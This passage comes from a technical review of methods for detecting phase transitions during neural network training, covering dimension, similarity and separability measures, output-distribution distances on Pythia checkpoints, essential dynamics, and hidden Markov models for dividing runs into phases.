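Bending a line into a circle raises the PCA effective dimension from 1 to 2 but leaves the intrinsic dimension at 1. Intrinsic dimension changes when points that filled a region collapse onto a surface or curve, or spread out from one. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* finds that linear and nonlinear dimension measures capture complementary aspects of language-model representations.

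### Intrinsic dimension and curvature on synthetic language

In *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) used TwoNN to look for the point at which a language model begins to represent grammatical and semantic categories. They generated 25,000 artificial sentences such as "noun2 verb3 noun5", in which every word has a known part of speech and role (for example, the agent who performs an action). They then trained transformers with one to three layers and 110,000 to 749,000 parameters to predict the next word, for 500 epochs or about 78,000 steps.

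Every 500 steps, one study averaged the intrinsic dimension over the layers and computed a curvature score from the Hessian. The curvature was high early in training and later fell, while the dimension rose and then levelled off. The study places the transition where the two curves cross, at around step 5,000 in the largest model and after step 30,000 in the smallest. The overall pattern remained when the feed-forward layers were removed or only one attention head was left.

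The point where the dimension and curvature curves cross is a poor way to date the transition, because the curves have different units. Doubling the scale of the curvature axis moves the crossing without changing the network. The rise in dimension and the fall in curvature are better evidence of the transition, but they happen over intervals too long to date it precisely.

Aljaafari and colleagues compared the crossing with the output of classifiers trained to recognize linguistic categories in the finished network's activations. Near the crossing in the three-layer model, the classifiers' confidence dipped in the middle layer and rose in the last one. This suggests a connection, but an earlier checkpoint could represent the same category along different directions, which a classifier fitted to the finished network would miss. The model's outputs were also consistent with the semantic categories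 early in training, while the internal representations were still changing. The geometric change may therefore be real, but there is little evidence that it marks the point where the model acquired these categories.

The researchers had also expected mutual information, a measure of how much a layer's activations reveal about the input, to fall at the transition. They estimated it by training a small extra network at each chosen checkpoint. The estimates sometimes dipped near the transition but fluctuated so much that they left them out of their main results. Tracking every measure lengthened a run of the largest model from 34 minutes to 139.

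### Similarity between successive checkpoints

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the activations of two checkpoints directly. After subtracting the column averages, researchers compute $K=AA^{T}$, an $n\times n$ table of how similar each pair of inputs is. They do the same at the other checkpoint to get $K'$, and then calculate

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,K')=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}'^2}}.$$

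The result is 1 if the two clouds have the same shape, even if one is rotated or uniformly enlarged. It falls when the network changes which inputs it represents as similar.

CKA can therefore detect reorganizations that leave the effective dimension unchanged. If the variances are again 4, 1 and 1, and the network replaces the strongest direction with an unrelated one of equal variance, the participation ratio stays at 2.0, but the CKA between the checkpoints before and after the change is only $2/18\approx 0.11$. If the network replaces one of the weaker directions instead, the CKA is $17/18\approx 0.94$. CKA could therefore easily miss a new feature with small variance, even if that feature is essential to a computation.

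The spacing of checkpoints also affects the measured similarity. If checkpoints are saved at steps 100, 200, 400 and 800, a network that drifts at a steady rate will show falling similarity between consecutive checkpoints because each gap is twice as long as the last. Comparing checkpoints a fixed number of steps apart avoids this. Even then, a dip in CKA shows only that the representation changed, which may not improve the network's performance.

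### Class separability

Class separability measures how far a network's activations cluster by the correct answer. One common version, the Fisher criterion, is the share of total variance that lies between the class averages:

$$\mathrm{Sep}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)}{\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)+\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)$ is the sum of squared distances from each class average to the overall average, weighted by class size, and $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)$ is the sum of squared distances from each point to its own class average. Separability is 0 when the class averages coincide and 1 when each class has shrunk to its own single point.

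Separability rises when classes move apart or become more compact, but it can also change when the information available to a classifier stays the same. An example from Chou and colleagues has two classes whose averages are 0.2 apart. The variance within each class is 0.01 along the line between the averages and 10 at right angles to it. Separability is only 0.001, although the best straight boundary classifies 84% of points correctly. If the irrelevant variance fell from 10 to 0.01, separability would rise to 0.33, but the best boundary would still classify 84% correctly.

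### Counting jumps in separability

In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) asked whether the number of sudden changes in separability predicts how well an image classifier will perform. Jithendrakumar took three networks, with 18, 50 and 101 layers, that were already trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and trained them for another 50 epochs on new images. Every five epochs, he or she computed separability in four blocks of layers on 1,000 training images. A change of more than 5% of the starting value in any block counted as a phase transition.

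The table gives the average number of transitions and the test accuracy over 75 runs. The last two columns give the correlation between the two, first across all runs on a dataset and then after controlling for the network used.

| Dataset | 18 layers | 50 layers | 101 layers | Correlation | Controlling for network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7 (85.5%) | 7.7 (79.6%) | 8.7 (74.0%) | −0.84 | +0.04 |
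| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 (56.6%) | 7.8 (49.1%) | 7.8 (46.2%) | −0.87 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | 6.6 (47.3%) | 8.2 (47.3%) | 8.6 (43.9%) | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.4 (64.9%) | 7.2 (65.7%) | 8.0 (63.1%) | −0.19 | −0.24 |

(TinyImageNet has 200 categories. In CIFAR-10-C, the networks train on normal CIFAR-10 images and the test images are corrupted.)

The first two correlations are strong, but mostly because the smallest network had fewer transitions and higher accuracy. None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant. On CIFAR-100, a correlation of −0.69 remains, assuming accuracy changes linearly with the number of layers. There is little reason to assume this with only three networks, and Jithendrakumar doesn't claim the result without that assumption.

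It is also doubtful that these events are phase transitions. With measurements every five epochs, a run has only about ten intervals in which an event can occur, and the two larger networks had one in most of them. If a block's separability rose smoothly from 0.20 to 0.32, it would change by 6% of its starting value in each of ten intervals, and each change would count as a transition. The count may therefore measure only how much the representation changed in total. Testing other thresholds would help settle this, but the study did not keep the separability curves needed to do so.

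### Does a measure that needs labels count as task-agnostic?

Like validation accuracy, class separability counts as task-agnostic because it needs the right answers but no theory of how the network finds them. It stops being task-agnostic if researchers use knowledge of the mechanism to choose the classes. In binary addition, for example, they could group inputs by the carry bit instead of the answer, and the same formula would give a progress measure for carrying. Class separability is harder to apply to ordinary language modelling, which has no obvious set of classes. Grouping texts by their next token would leave most tokens with very few examples. Aljaafari and colleagues could use semantic roles as classes only because they had generated the sentences themselves.

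A measure that uses the final answer as the label can also miss hidden progress, which is the kind that makes task-agnostic measures attractive. Suppose a network has to learn whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. A network that has isolated two of the three bits has made progress, but those two bits alone don't help predict the answer. The two classes therefore have the same average representation, and separability stays at zero until the network uses the third bit. PCA effective dimension or CKA might detect the earlier progress.

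### Representation and readout during grokking

Held-out accuracy can be low because a network's representations are poor, or because its final layer makes bad use of good ones. To tell these apart, Chou and colleagues split a network into an encoder $\phi$, which produces the last hidden layer's activations, and a readout $W$, the matrix that turns them into logits:

$$f(x)=W\phi(x).$$

They propose several observables, of which three are the most useful here:

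- **Critical dimension** is roughly the smallest number of dimensions into which one can randomly project the activations and still separate the classes with a flat boundary at least half the time. Lower values mean the classes are easier to separate.
- **Linear probe accuracy** is the accuracy of a new readout, trained on the frozen activations with strong weight decay. If it is much higher than the network's own accuracy, the readout is at fault.
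- **Kernel-label alignment** is the CKA between the table of input similarities and a table showing which inputs share a label. It indicates how quickly a new readout would start to learn from these activations.

They computed these measures for modular addition, the composition of permutations of five objects, and the parity of three hidden bits among 40. They trained both a small transformer and a simpler feed-forward network on each task, with three seeds. They defined the start of grokking by a small rise in held-out accuracy. On training inputs, between 20% and 80% of the total fall in critical dimension happened before that point. On held-out inputs, between 5% and 50% did.

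Critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. This is good evidence against the theory that representations stay almost fixed until grokking begins. The gradual fall shows hidden progress but no clear boundary between phases. The phases in the analysis came from the accuracy curves.

The gap between training and held-out alignment peaked at about the time training accuracy reached its ceiling, then shrank as grokking finished. Chou and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the readout is learning to fit the training data specifically. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking, but those runs also used different settings. For example, one comparison run trained on 75% of the permutation pairs instead of 42%, which could have narrowed the gap by itself.

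Chou and colleagues then applied the same observables to the MNIST form of grokking that Liu and colleagues produced by enlarging the initial weights and using only 1,000 images. Before test accuracy rose, linear probe accuracy fell and critical dimension increased. The representations were getting worse, so they regard this as spurious grokking caused by the training recipe. The pattern disappeared when they used normal initial weights and 10,000 images, although they changed both at once. Prakash and Martin's first experiments used a similar recipe, which is one reason to be cautious about applying their MNIST results to modular addition.

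The last experiment concerned epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again during one run. Chou and colleagues produced it by giving some CIFAR-10 images the wrong labels. While test error was rising, critical dimension increased and alignment with the correct labels weakened. During the recovery, alignment with the noisy training labels became stronger than alignment with the correct ones. Neither the temporary rise in error nor these changes appeared without label noise. The measures suggest that the recovery doesn't simply reverse the earlier damage, which test error alone can't show.

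### Layer, input sample and scale

All of these measures depend on the layer they are computed from. If the dimension rises from 5 to 10 in one layer while it falls from 10 to 5 in another, the average stays at 7.5 and doesn't show the transition. Computing a separate curve for each layer avoids this problem but increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of four layers had an independent 10% chance of a false jump, a rule that accepts a jump in any layer would have a 34% chance of a false alarm. To reduce this risk, researchers can choose the layer before looking at the curves or require several layers to agree. Chou and colleagues used only the last hidden layer, so their results don't show when earlier layers changed.

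The choice of inputs can change both the values and the apparent timing of a transition, as the different ranges for training and held-out inputs show. Small samples also bias the participation ratio downward. A cloud of activations with 128 equally strong directions has a true participation ratio of 128, but the estimate is about 64 from 128 inputs and about 113 from 1,000. Class separability is instead biased upward, because averages over a few images are very noisy. With 1,000 images in 200 classes, or five per class, completely random activations would have an average separability of about 0.20. The remedy is to use the same inputs throughout training, increase their number until the curve stops changing, and repeat the analysis on a second sample. If the boundary moves, it reflects the choice of inputs more than a change in the network.

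Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number does not change any of the four measures defined at the start of this section, because the factor cancels, but rescaling individual units does change them. Suppose three uncorrelated ReLU units have variances 4, 1 and 1. Halving the first unit's activations and doubling the weights that read from it leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the participation ratio rises from 2.0 to 3.0. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation removes this dependence. However, it also amplifies units that carry mostly noise and discards real differences in variance, so any set of uncorrelated units has an effective dimension equal to the number of units. Computing the curve both ways is therefore safer, and a jump that appears in only one version is best treated as a possible change of scale until another measure confirms the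 jump.

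## Measures computed from a model's outputs

Measures computed from a network's outputs stay the same when its units are rescaled in a way that changes the weights and activations but not the outputs. They also work on a model whose weights are private, as long as the probability of each possible answer is available. Their main weakness is that they can miss an internal reorganization that barely changes the outputs.

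### Loss, accuracy and prediction entropy

| Measure | What it averages | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | minus the log of the right answer's probability, on training examples | yes |
| Held-out loss | the same, on unseen examples | yes |
| Accuracy | whether the most probable answer is right | yes |
| Prediction entropy | how widely the probability is spread over the answers | no |

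For a language model the correct answers cost nothing, because the right answer is whatever token comes next in the text.

Accuracy discards the most information. Suppose the right answer's logit is 8 below the highest one at one checkpoint and 1 below it at the next. Accuracy is zero at both checkpoints, even though the right answer is much closer to having the highest logit at the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends that grokking experiments also report continuous quantities such as the loss and the margin, which is this gap between logits.

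Prediction entropy is the average over inputs of

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of answer $c$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In modular addition with 113 possible answers, uniform guessing gives $\ln 113\approx 4.73$ nats, and complete confidence in one answer gives 0. Putting 90% on one answer and spreading the rest evenly gives 0.80. The exponential $e^H$ converts these values into an effective number of answers (113, 1 and 2.2). Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use a related quantity, the effective number of plausible next steps, to study why language models often produce such similar answers after alignment training.

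If a network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers, its average loss equals its average entropy. A loss far above the entropy means the network is overconfident.

### A network that is confidently wrong

A network that has memorized its training pairs can be very confident about unseen pairs and still get them wrong. A held-out loss above 4.73, the loss from uniform guessing, is a sign of this. The table shows one unseen pair during an idealized transition, in which a wrong answer starts with 99% of the probability and the right answer ends with 99%. In each row, the other answers share the remaining 1% equally.

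| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99% | 0.009% | 9.32 | 0.10 |
| Halfway | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| After | 0.009% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The entropy is the same before and after the transition, so a low value does not show that a network is correct. But it rises while the probability is split between the two answers and falls once one of them has most of it, so a temporary bump could mark the transition. If different pairs switch at different times, the bump in the average over pairs will be lower and wider.

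Entropy can also change while the model's answers stay the same. If the right answer's logit is 5 and the other 112 are 0, the entropy is 2.71. Doubling all the logits lowers it to 0.06, and the right answer still ranks first. Weight decay shrinks the weights during cleanup and may shrink the logits too, so some of the change in entropy could come only from the scale of the logits.

Another measure, the MP ratio, requires no assumptions about the architecture or the loss function. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) tests it on addition modulo 37, where it signalled both the rise in accuracy and a later phase in which the losses and the weight norm converged. Ordinary curves of accuracy, loss and weight norm already show both events, so these results don't establish that the ratio could detect circuit formation.

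### Comparing outputs on either side of a step

The first and last rows of the table have the same entropy because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is probable. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) compare the distributions directly in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*. They look for points where the distribution of a model's output texts changes rapidly as a setting, such as the training step, varies.

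For each candidate step, they average the output distributions of the $L$ checkpoints before it to get $P_{\text{left}}$, and of the $L$ checkpoints after it to get $P_{\text{right}}$. They measure the difference by a statistical distance that they call the linear dissimilarity, which simplifies to

$$D=\frac12\sum_x\frac{\left(P_{\text{left}}(x)-P_{\text{right}}(x)\right)^2}{P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x)},$$

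where $x$ runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A transition should appear as a peak in $D$. Between the first and last rows of the table, $D$ is 0.99.

If only two texts are possible and their probabilities move from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, $D$ is 0.02. If they move from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, it is 0.64. For small changes, $D$ grows with the square of the change in probabilities, so saving checkpoints twice as often reduces $D$ for a steady drift to about a quarter of its value. Peaks from runs with different checkpoint spacing are therefore not comparable.

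Nobody can sum over every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens. Arnold and colleagues estimate $D$ from samples instead:

1. Generate a set of texts from each checkpoint.
2. Calculate the probability of each text under all $2L$ checkpoints, by multiplying its next-token probabilities.
3. Average these probabilities on each side, and calculate the chance $r$ that the text came from the side that really produced it, taking the two sides as equally likely beforehand.
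4. Average $2r-1$ over all the texts.

If the two sides are identical, $r$ is always 1/2 and the result is 0. Each text's score lies between −1 and 1, which keeps the sampling noise low. Arnold and colleagues also tried two better-known distances, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation. In their first test, all three measures peaked in the same place.

That test used a prompt with a known answer. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model trained to follow instructions, whether a number was larger than 42, and varied the number. $D$ peaked at 42, where the correct answer changes. It stayed flat for models without instruction training. Arnold's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Phase Transitions* (2025), reports similar results with other thresholds and wordings.

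A second test shows that a peak can reflect a real change in a model's outputs but have little to do with what the model understands about the prompt. When the prompt was just a number, every model in the Pythia family had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which uses one token for numbers just below 2021 and two from 2021 upwards.

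The method doesn't require the correct answers, but it detects any change in accuracy on the prompts it uses. If the chance of a right answer to a prompt rises from 20% to 50% between two checkpoints, $D$ between them must be at least 0.09, regardless of which answers count as right. $D$ would be just as large if the chance fell from 50% to 20%, so it doesn't show whether the model improved or got worse.

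### Pythia's outputs during training

Arnold and colleagues compared published checkpoints from throughout the training of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, at intervals of 1,000 steps (which they call epochs). As prompts, they used 20 excerpts from web pages and seven very short texts, such as "I" and "?". They generated 1,536 ten-token texts per prompt at each checkpoint.

With $L=6$, the outputs changed most at the start of training, with another peak around step 80,000. The same distance applied to histograms of the attention weights peaked around steps 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000, depending on the layer. With $L=1$, the short prompts gave clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, which at first sight match the changes in the weights.

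But each of these three peaks came from a single odd checkpoint, not a transition between phases. After the odd checkpoint, the outputs returned almost to what they had been, which Arnold and colleagues confirmed by comparing the checkpoints immediately before and after it. A larger $L$ suppresses such outliers. If one checkpoint's outputs had no overlap with those of its neighbours, and the neighbours' outputs were identical to each other, $D$ would be 1 with $L=1$ but only 0.09 with $L=6$. A complete and lasting change would give 1 in both cases.

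A larger $L$ lowers the resolution. With $L=6$ and checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the first candidate with six checkpoints on each side is at about step 5,500, so the method cannot date any earlier change, even though the model was learning fastest then.

Arnold's later thesis is more cautious than the original paper. It describes the peak at step 80,000 as a small bump and concludes that the weight changes in the intermediate layers had little lasting effect on the outputs. These changes may have been brief instabilities in training. There was no independent evidence of when any transition occurred in this run, so the experiment identified candidate training steps without testing them.

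The timing of some peaks also depended on the prompt. This is a weakness for finding a single transition point for the whole network, but it could help show when the network learns particular skills. Arnold and colleagues suggest automatically monitoring many prompts on different topics, without a separate scoring rule for each.

### Changes with sampling temperature

Arnold and colleagues also kept the weights fixed and varied the sampling temperature, a setting for generating text. (It is unrelated to the training noise that Schürholt and colleagues call temperature.) The model divides its logits $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

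$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At temperatures near $T=0$ the model always chooses the most probable token, and at very high temperatures it chooses almost uniformly. For one prompt and ten-token outputs, the smallest Pythia model had peaks in $D$ at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. These peaks separate three regimes: a "frozen" one with almost no variation, a coherent one and a disordered one.

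In the thesis, Arnold lengthened the outputs from 10 to 1,000 tokens, and both peaks became taller and sharper. The upper peak was now at a temperature of about 0.75 and moved to higher temperatures as the outputs grew, while the lower one moved towards zero. Some of the extra height is expected, because a longer text contains more evidence about the temperature that produced it. *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) offers independent support, reporting that two statistical laws of human writing held for generated text only in a narrow range of temperatures, close to 1 for most models without instruction training.

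However, the upper change may not be a phase transition in the sense used in physics. Arnold and colleagues found a similar change in a crude model that picks words by their overall frequency and ignores context, and they suggest calling it a crossover. It also separates temperature settings rather than stages of training, since the network learns nothing as the temperature changes. Studies of training should use the same temperature at every checkpoint, because changing it would alter both $D$ and the prediction entropy.

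### Essential dynamics

Essential dynamics summarizes a whole run as one curve. The technique dates from 1993 and comes from the study of how proteins move. Hoogland and colleagues used it in the first version of their study, on the same two transformers whose LLC curves they divided into stages. It has three steps:

1. Run a fixed set of inputs through every checkpoint.
2. Join all the outputs from one checkpoint into a single long row of numbers, and stack the rows.
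3. Apply PCA to the stack and keep the few directions in which the rows vary most.

Each point in this PCA is a whole checkpoint, rather than one input at one checkpoint as in the previous section. Joining the points in order gives the path of the network's behaviour during training. Hoogland and colleagues kept components that together explained about 70% of the variance.

They looked for developmental events at the turning points of this path. At each point they drew the circle that best fits the path there, so a tight bend gets a small circle. They then traced the centres of the circles and looked for cusps, sharp points that occur where the path's bend is locally tightest or gentlest. They counted a cusp only if it appeared at the same time and the same coordinates in several two-dimensional views. They found two in the language model and worked back from the position of each to the outputs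 it represented. They linked one cusp to predicting that the next token starts with a space, and the other to the induction mechanism.

Olsson and colleagues had used a similar method in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), applying PCA to the loss on each token. The resulting curves for several models turned during the same period that in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text, abruptly improved. A one-layer model, a useful control because it cannot form induction heads, showed no such turn. The agreement in timing is weaker evidence, because Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning from token losses, using those at different positions in the text.

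A turning point can also appear when nothing has happened. In a long random walk through a space with many dimensions, the first two principal components are approximately

$$x=\cos(\pi t/T),\qquad y=\cos(2\pi t/T)=2x^2-1,$$

where $t$ is now the time and $T$ the length of the walk. Plotted against each other they form a parabola, with its sharpest bend exactly halfway through. The first three components also contain about 83% of the variance, so capturing 70% is no evidence of a meaningful path. Requiring the cusp to appear in several views helps, because the same walk is nearly straight at its halfway point when one plots the first component against the third. In the later version of their study, Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries from the LLC alone, and they cite earlier warnings about using dimensionality reduction on neural network training.

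Comparing several networks gives better evidence that a path is real, because independent random walks would not follow the same route. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) describes work by Mao and colleagues in which networks of many designs and sizes traced similar low-dimensional paths through the space of predicted probabilities. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) projects many runs into one shared space. Some of its transformers first approached a general method for linear regression, then moved towards a solution specialized to the tasks in their training data. The study also measured the distances to these two solutions directly from the outputs, so the result does not depend on the shape of a projected curve. Unlike drawing the curve, measuring these distances requires knowing the candidate solutions in advance.

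Essential dynamics works only in retrospect. PCA computes its directions from all the checkpoints, so adding later checkpoints can move or remove an earlier turning point.

### Whether outputs are enough

Arnold and colleagues say their method has the advantage of not needing access to the weights. They also point out that accuracy may not reveal a change of algorithm when the old and new algorithms perform equally well. Comparing whole distributions reduces this problem, because two algorithms usually give different probabilities to the wrong answers. But if two algorithms produce the same probabilities on every prompt tested, $D$ is zero.

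For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues calculated restricted loss by filtering the logits, so the outputs already contained evidence of the rotation circuit while held-out loss was flat. A general output measure might detect the same change without a list of key frequencies, but it would probably have to use logits, because probabilities barely change once a network is confident. If the right answer's logit rises from 10 to 20 while the other 112 logits stay at 0, its probability increases only from 99.5% to almost 100%, and $D$ is about 0.003.

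The outputs can therefore change while the loss stays flat. This limits what we can conclude from the quiet features that Naidu and colleagues found. Those features formed while the loss was nearly flat, but other output measures might have changed.

The choice of inputs also matters, because a measure computed on one set of inputs can miss changes that appear on another. In one run described in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026), validation loss fell steadily from about 10 to 1.2 over 10,000 steps, while accuracy on a set of out-of-distribution test inputs swung between 40% and 78% before settling below 20%.

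In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the early stages of the induction circuit had no measurable effect on the outputs, so an output measure would have missed them even with better inputs. It could still have detected the common phrases that the model was learning at the time.

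## Collecting measurements and cutting them into phases

Each measure in the last four sections turns a checkpoint into a number. To divide training into phases using these numbers, researchers must choose which checkpoints to save, how to clean up the curve, and what rule to use for placing the boundaries between phases. Any of these choices can move a boundary or create one, even if the training run is unchanged.

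### Which checkpoints to save

No method can date a transition more precisely than the gap between checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues trained their regression transformer for 500,000 steps and saved 190 checkpoints, 100 spaced equally and 90 logarithmically. The equally spaced checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, which is too far apart to track the first stage, since it was over by step 1,000. If the logarithmic ones begin at step 1, each comes about 16% later than the one before, and about half of them fall before step 1,000. But only about six fall in the fourth stage, between steps 126,000 and 320,000, compared with 39 of the equally spaced ones.

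Researchers can save a small network's weights very often. Hoogland and colleagues saved their language model every 10 steps, which gave 5,000 checkpoints, but used only every tenth one for most of the analysis. At four bytes per weight, the 5,000 checkpoints take up about 67 gigabytes. The same schedule for a model with 7 billion weights would need about 140 terabytes. Computing the measures during training and discarding the weights avoids the storage, but then nobody can go back and try a new measure.

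### Noise, smoothing and standardization

If researchers test each checkpoint on a fresh sample of 1,000 examples, the measured accuracy will typically change by about 2 percentage points from one checkpoint to the next, even if the true accuracy stays at 50%. Using the same examples for every checkpoint removes most of this variation, because an unusually hard example is hard at both checkpoints. The same reasoning applies to estimating the LLC, for which Hoogland and colleagues gave the sampler the same batches at every checkpoint.

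Smoothing reduces the remaining noise but also blurs the transitions. A moving average over five checkpoints turns a sudden jump into a ramp five checkpoints long, which can't be distinguished from a real ramp of that length. The amount of smoothing, like the checkpoint spacing, therefore limits how precisely a transition can be located.

Anyone who combines several measures also has to put them on a common scale, since a weight norm may be in the hundreds while the variance of the weights is in the thousandths. The usual method is to convert each value $z_t$ into a z-score,

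$$\tilde z_t=\frac{z_t-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the same measure over the whole run. Hu and colleagues did this separately for each of their runs.

Standardizing discards the size of a change. After it, a norm that drifts from 100 to 101 has the same spread as a norm that doubles. Standardizing also makes the curve depend on when training stopped. Suppose a measure jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through a run. Its z-scores are −1 before the jump and +1 after it, a difference of 2. If training continues until the jump is only a tenth of the way through the run, the z-scores become −3 and +0.33, a difference of 3.3. To limit this effect, Hu and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation from at most the first 1,000 checkpoints.

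The number of seeds matters because unusual runs can be the informative ones. If one run in ten takes a different route, five seeds have a 59% chance of missing it, and 40 seeds have a 1.5% chance. Hu and colleagues trained 40 runs for each of their tasks and recommend using many seeds. Most studies of transformers use far fewer. Hoogland and colleagues used five, and *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* reports three for its main model.

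### What the measures cost

One gradient step, a forward and a backward pass on one batch of examples, is a convenient unit for comparing amounts of computation. The backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass.

| Measure | Work at each checkpoint | Rough cost in gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Size and spread of the weights | read the weights once | almost none |
| Activations or outputs | a forward pass on the fixed inputs | one third per batch |
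| Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue | perhaps 50 products of the Hessian with a vector | 100 or more |
| LLC | several chains of sampling steps | thousands |

Some weight measures take more computation than the first row suggests. Computing all of a matrix's singular values takes time that grows with the cube of its width, so for large models Hu and colleagues recommend approximate methods that work on a compressed version of the matrix.

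The LLC takes far more computation than the other measures. For Hoogland and colleagues' language model, estimating it at one checkpoint took 4,000 sampling steps, each needing about as much computation as a training step because the batch size was the same. Training took 50,000 steps, so estimates at 500 checkpoints would need about 40 times as much computation as training. This roughly matches the reported times of 6 GPU-hours for training and about 200 for the LLC curve.

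To save computation, one can calculate the measures that are quick to compute throughout training and estimate the LLC only near the points where they change. But the main reason to use the LLC is to find transitions that the other measures miss, and this approach can't find them.

### How a hidden Markov model works

A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats a run as a series of jumps among a few states that nobody observes directly. Each checkpoint is in exactly one of $K$ states, and the states stand for phases. The model consists of three sets of numbers:

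- the **initial probabilities** $\pi_k$, which give the chance that a run starts in state $k$;
- the **transition probabilities** $A_{jk}$, which give the chance that a run in state $j$ at one checkpoint is in state $k$ at the next;
- the **emission distributions**, which describe the measurements that each state tends to produce.

In a Gaussian HMM, each emission distribution is a bell curve with its own mean $\mu_k$ and variance. If there are several measures, the mean becomes a list of numbers and the variance becomes a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which also describes how the measures vary together. The probability of a sequence of states $s$ together with the measurements $z$ is

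$$p(s,z)=\pi_{s_1}\,\mathcal N(z_1;\mu_{s_1},\Sigma_{s_1})\prod_{t=2}^{T}A_{s_{t-1}s_t}\,\mathcal N(z_t;\mu_{s_t},\Sigma_{s_t}),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of the bell curve at the measured value. A sequence scores well if each measurement is typical of its state and if the states change only when the transition probabilities make a change likely.

The transition probabilities keep the model from switching states at every unusual checkpoint. Suppose two states have means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.25, and a run stays in its current state with probability 0.98 at each checkpoint. A measurement of 0.6, taken alone, has an 83% chance of coming from the second state. If the checkpoints on both sides are certainly in the first state, that chance falls to 0.2%, because the run would have to switch states twice in a row. If the previous checkpoint is certainly in the first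 state and the next one is certainly in the second, the chance is 83% again, because the run has to switch once in either case.

Nobody knows the means, variances and probabilities in advance, so the computer estimates them from the data with the Baum–Welch algorithm:

1. Start from a guess at all the parameters.
2. Using these values, calculate the probability that each checkpoint is in each state and the probability of each possible jump. This takes one pass forwards through the run and one pass backwards, so every probability reflects both earlier and later measurements.
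3. Re-estimate the parameters as weighted averages. For example, the new mean of a state is the average of all the measurements, weighted by their probability of belonging to that state.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the measurements, stops rising.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Researchers therefore run it from several starting guesses and keep the best result.

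The last step is decoding, which assigns a state to every checkpoint. The standard method, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the most probable sequence of states. A boundary lies between any two consecutive checkpoints with different states.

Two of the model's assumptions fit training poorly. It assumes that the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the run has been in it, but real phases may have a typical length. It also measures time in checkpoints rather than training steps, so it treats a gap of 10 steps and a gap of 10,000 as equal. If checkpoints are spaced logarithmically, a state that lasts 50 checkpoints could be very short early in training and very long later.

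### Choosing the number of states

Adding a state can always improve the fit, so the likelihood alone would favour having as many states as possible. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln L+p\ln n.$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of observations. Researchers choose the number of states that gives the lowest BIC.

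Take a single measure at 200 checkpoints. A model with $K$ states has $K$ means, $K$ variances, $K(K-1)$ free transition probabilities and $K-1$ free initial probabilities. That makes 7 parameters for two states and 14 for three. The third state therefore adds 7 parameters, and the log-likelihood has to rise by more than

$$\frac{7\ln 200}{2}\approx 18.5$$

to justify it. A fourth state adds 9 parameters, so it requires a further rise of 23.8.

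Each state needs many more parameters when the model uses several measures at once. With 14 measures and unrestricted covariance matrices, every state has 14 means and 105 variances and covariances. A six-state model then has 749 parameters, while a run with 200 checkpoints gives only 2,800 numbers. Hu and colleagues could fit such models because they pooled the runs for each task. They fitted the HMM to 80% of the runs and used the BIC on the rest to choose the number of states.

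### Training maps from 40 runs

Hu and colleagues studied how random seeds affect training. They computed the 14 weight metrics described earlier at every checkpoint, fitted an HMM and drew the result as a *training map*. Each state is a point on the map, and an arrow joins two states if at least one run moved between them. To label an arrow, they compared the average metrics of the two states and chose the metrics that most affected the probability of the new state.

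In modular addition, the map had six states. Every run began in state 1, where it memorized the training pairs, and reached a low loss in state 3. The fastest runs went there directly, while slower ones passed through state 2 or through states 5 and 2. The fastest generalization came with an intermediate drop in the weight norm. Relative to state 1, the L2 norm was lower by 1.68 standard deviations in state 3, by 0.59 in state 2 and by 2.08 in state 5.

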